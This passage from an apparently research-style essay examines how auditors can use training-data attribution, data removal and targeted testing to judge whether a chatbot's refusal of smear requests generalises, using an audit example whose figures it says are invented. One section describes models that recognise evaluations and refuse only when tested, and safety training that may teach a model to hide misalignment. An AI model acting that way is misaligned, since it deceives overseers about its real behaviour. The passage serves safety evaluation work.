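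Direct tests will usually have changed the odds already. If good test results have raised the probability to 75 percent, the odds are 3 to 1. Multiplying them by 0.7/0.4 to account for a broad origin gives 5.25 to 1, or 84 percent. But this counts some evidence twice if behaviors with broad origins also tend to pass the tests. If, among behaviors that pass, 60 percent of those that carry over have a broad origin, compared with 50 percent of those that don't, then a broad origin raises the probability only from 75 to 78 percent. That would seldom change a decision about releasing a model.

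### An audit of one refusal

Suppose an auditor has full access to the fine-tuning data of a chatbot that refuses 95 percent of requests to spread lies about a competitor, and the developer wants to know whether the refusal will hold in new situations. The auditor builds the query from refusals the chatbot wrote. This matters because Nautiyal found that the gradient of the planted word matched queries built from real replies in all three runs, but not queries made by putting the word at the start of a reply.

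All the results in the table are invented.

| Step | Result | Conclusion the auditor may draw |
|---|---|---|
| Influence scores | 70 of the top 100 texts are essays on the harm that lies do | Giving these texts slightly more weight would probably make refusal more likely |
| Grouping of near-copies | 4,000 refusals share one template, and each has a low score | The ranking can't decide between the essays and the template |
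| Removal, over five runs | Refusals fall to 91 percent without the essays and 52 percent without the template; they stay above 90 percent in the random and keyword controls | With this training procedure, the refusal depends mainly on the templated group |
| Token-matched swap | On existing tests in unfamiliar situations, refusals rise from 58 to 76 percent with varied replies, and to 60 percent with a new template | Varied replies would have taught this model a refusal that carries over further |
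| Written prediction | The auditor predicts 85 percent refusals for unfamiliar industries and 45 percent for tasks with tools; the results are 90 and 40 percent | Origin helped to predict these two results |
| Internal features | Suppressing the main refusal features cuts refusals from 95 to 20 percent on familiar requests, from 90 to 22 percent in unfamiliar industries, and from 40 to 38 percent in tasks with tools | The same mechanism works in unfamiliar industries but not in tasks with tools |

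An auditor who stopped after the first step would have called the origin broad and reassured the developer. The removal step changed the label to "templated", but that label alone would also have been misleading, because the refusal held in unfamiliar industries. The auditor predicted this because the 4,000 requests covered many industries, and predicted the failure with tools because none of the requests involved tools. A colleague who knew only the earlier test results predicted 60 percent for both situations and was off by 30 and 20 points, while the auditor was off by 5 points on each.

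The auditor may now report that the chatbot refuses direct requests for smears in unfamiliar industries, using the same features as on familiar requests, and that nobody should rely on it to refuse smear requests during tasks with tools. The evidence doesn't support conclusions about the chatbot's general honesty or its other refusals. Two good predictions could be luck, so they don't show that knowing a behavior's origin would improve predictions for other behaviors.

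### Limits of access and cost

Few outsiders could carry out this audit, because most developers don't publish their training data. Removing a text from a stand-in collection, such as the one Vetter and colleagues used, can't show that the original model depended on that text.

Limited access to the model is a separate problem. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) tested attribution on models that had not been trained for the task, including some with random parameters, and found that one method, TRAK, still gave informative scores. But those tests used small image classifiers, and a network with random parameters hasn't learned any refusals to trace. Such scores might help an auditor choose data for a retraining test, but the auditor would still need to run the test.

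Retraining takes a lot of compute, even with full access. For 47 behaviors, with three removals each and five starting points, the proposed study would need 705 training runs before any swaps. Each run took Dai and colleagues about 21 GPU-hours with models of 67 million parameters, so the study would take nearly 15,000 GPU-hours at that size. Models that small can't hold a useful conversation, let alone refuse to write a smear. Fine-tuning a larger model on a modest dataset might be feasible, but repeating the pretraining of a frontier chatbot hundreds of times is not. Smaller models can only partly substitute for larger ones. Dai and colleagues cite evidence that training data affects small and large models in correlated ways, but they also expect the kinds of influential text to change with size.

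Models that recognize tests could undermine both direct tests and the origin evidence that has to improve on them. If a chatbot refuses smears only when it detects an evaluation, it will pass familiar tests and many unfamiliar ones. Reading the training data avoids this problem because the model can't change the data when it is examined. But to measure the effects of removing or swapping data, the auditor still has to test retrained models, which may also recognize tests. Chen and colleagues add that repeatedly safety-training a model after it fails tests may teach it to hide its misalignment.

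Average carry-over also predicts rare failures poorly, and these can matter most for safety. If a chatbot passes 300 independent tests without a failure, an auditor can be 95 percent confident only that its failure rate is below about 1 percent. At that rate, a million harmful requests could produce 10,000 harmful answers. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 tests without a failure, drawn from the situations the chatbot will face. A correlation between origin and average carry-over wouldn't much reduce the number of tests needed, because two behaviors with the same average can have very different worst cases.

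### Choosing what to test

Origin evidence is most useful for deciding which new situations to test. Choosing the wrong situation wastes one test, whereas relying on a wrong prediction as a safety argument could lead to the deployment of a model with a brittle refusal. In the imagined audit, the most useful fact about the template was that none of its 4,000 requests involved tools. The auditor could have tested the chatbot with tools as soon as they noticed that gap.

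*Chunky Post-Training* (2026) supports using data origin to choose tests. It traces unintended behaviors of a model trained on Tulu 3 to patterns in the data, and checks the causes by removing data. The causes were often simple, such as a correlation nobody had noticed or a narrow set of examples used to represent a broad concept. Each such pattern suggests a test. For example, if every harmful request in the data is short, an auditor can try long ones.

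Even weak leads can save a lot of effort. Suppose the refusal fails in 10 of 200 situations, and the auditor can test only 20. Testing 20 at random would find one failure on average. If gaps in the training data point to 40 situations, including 6 of the failures, testing 20 of those would find three on average, even though 85 percent of the leads are wrong.
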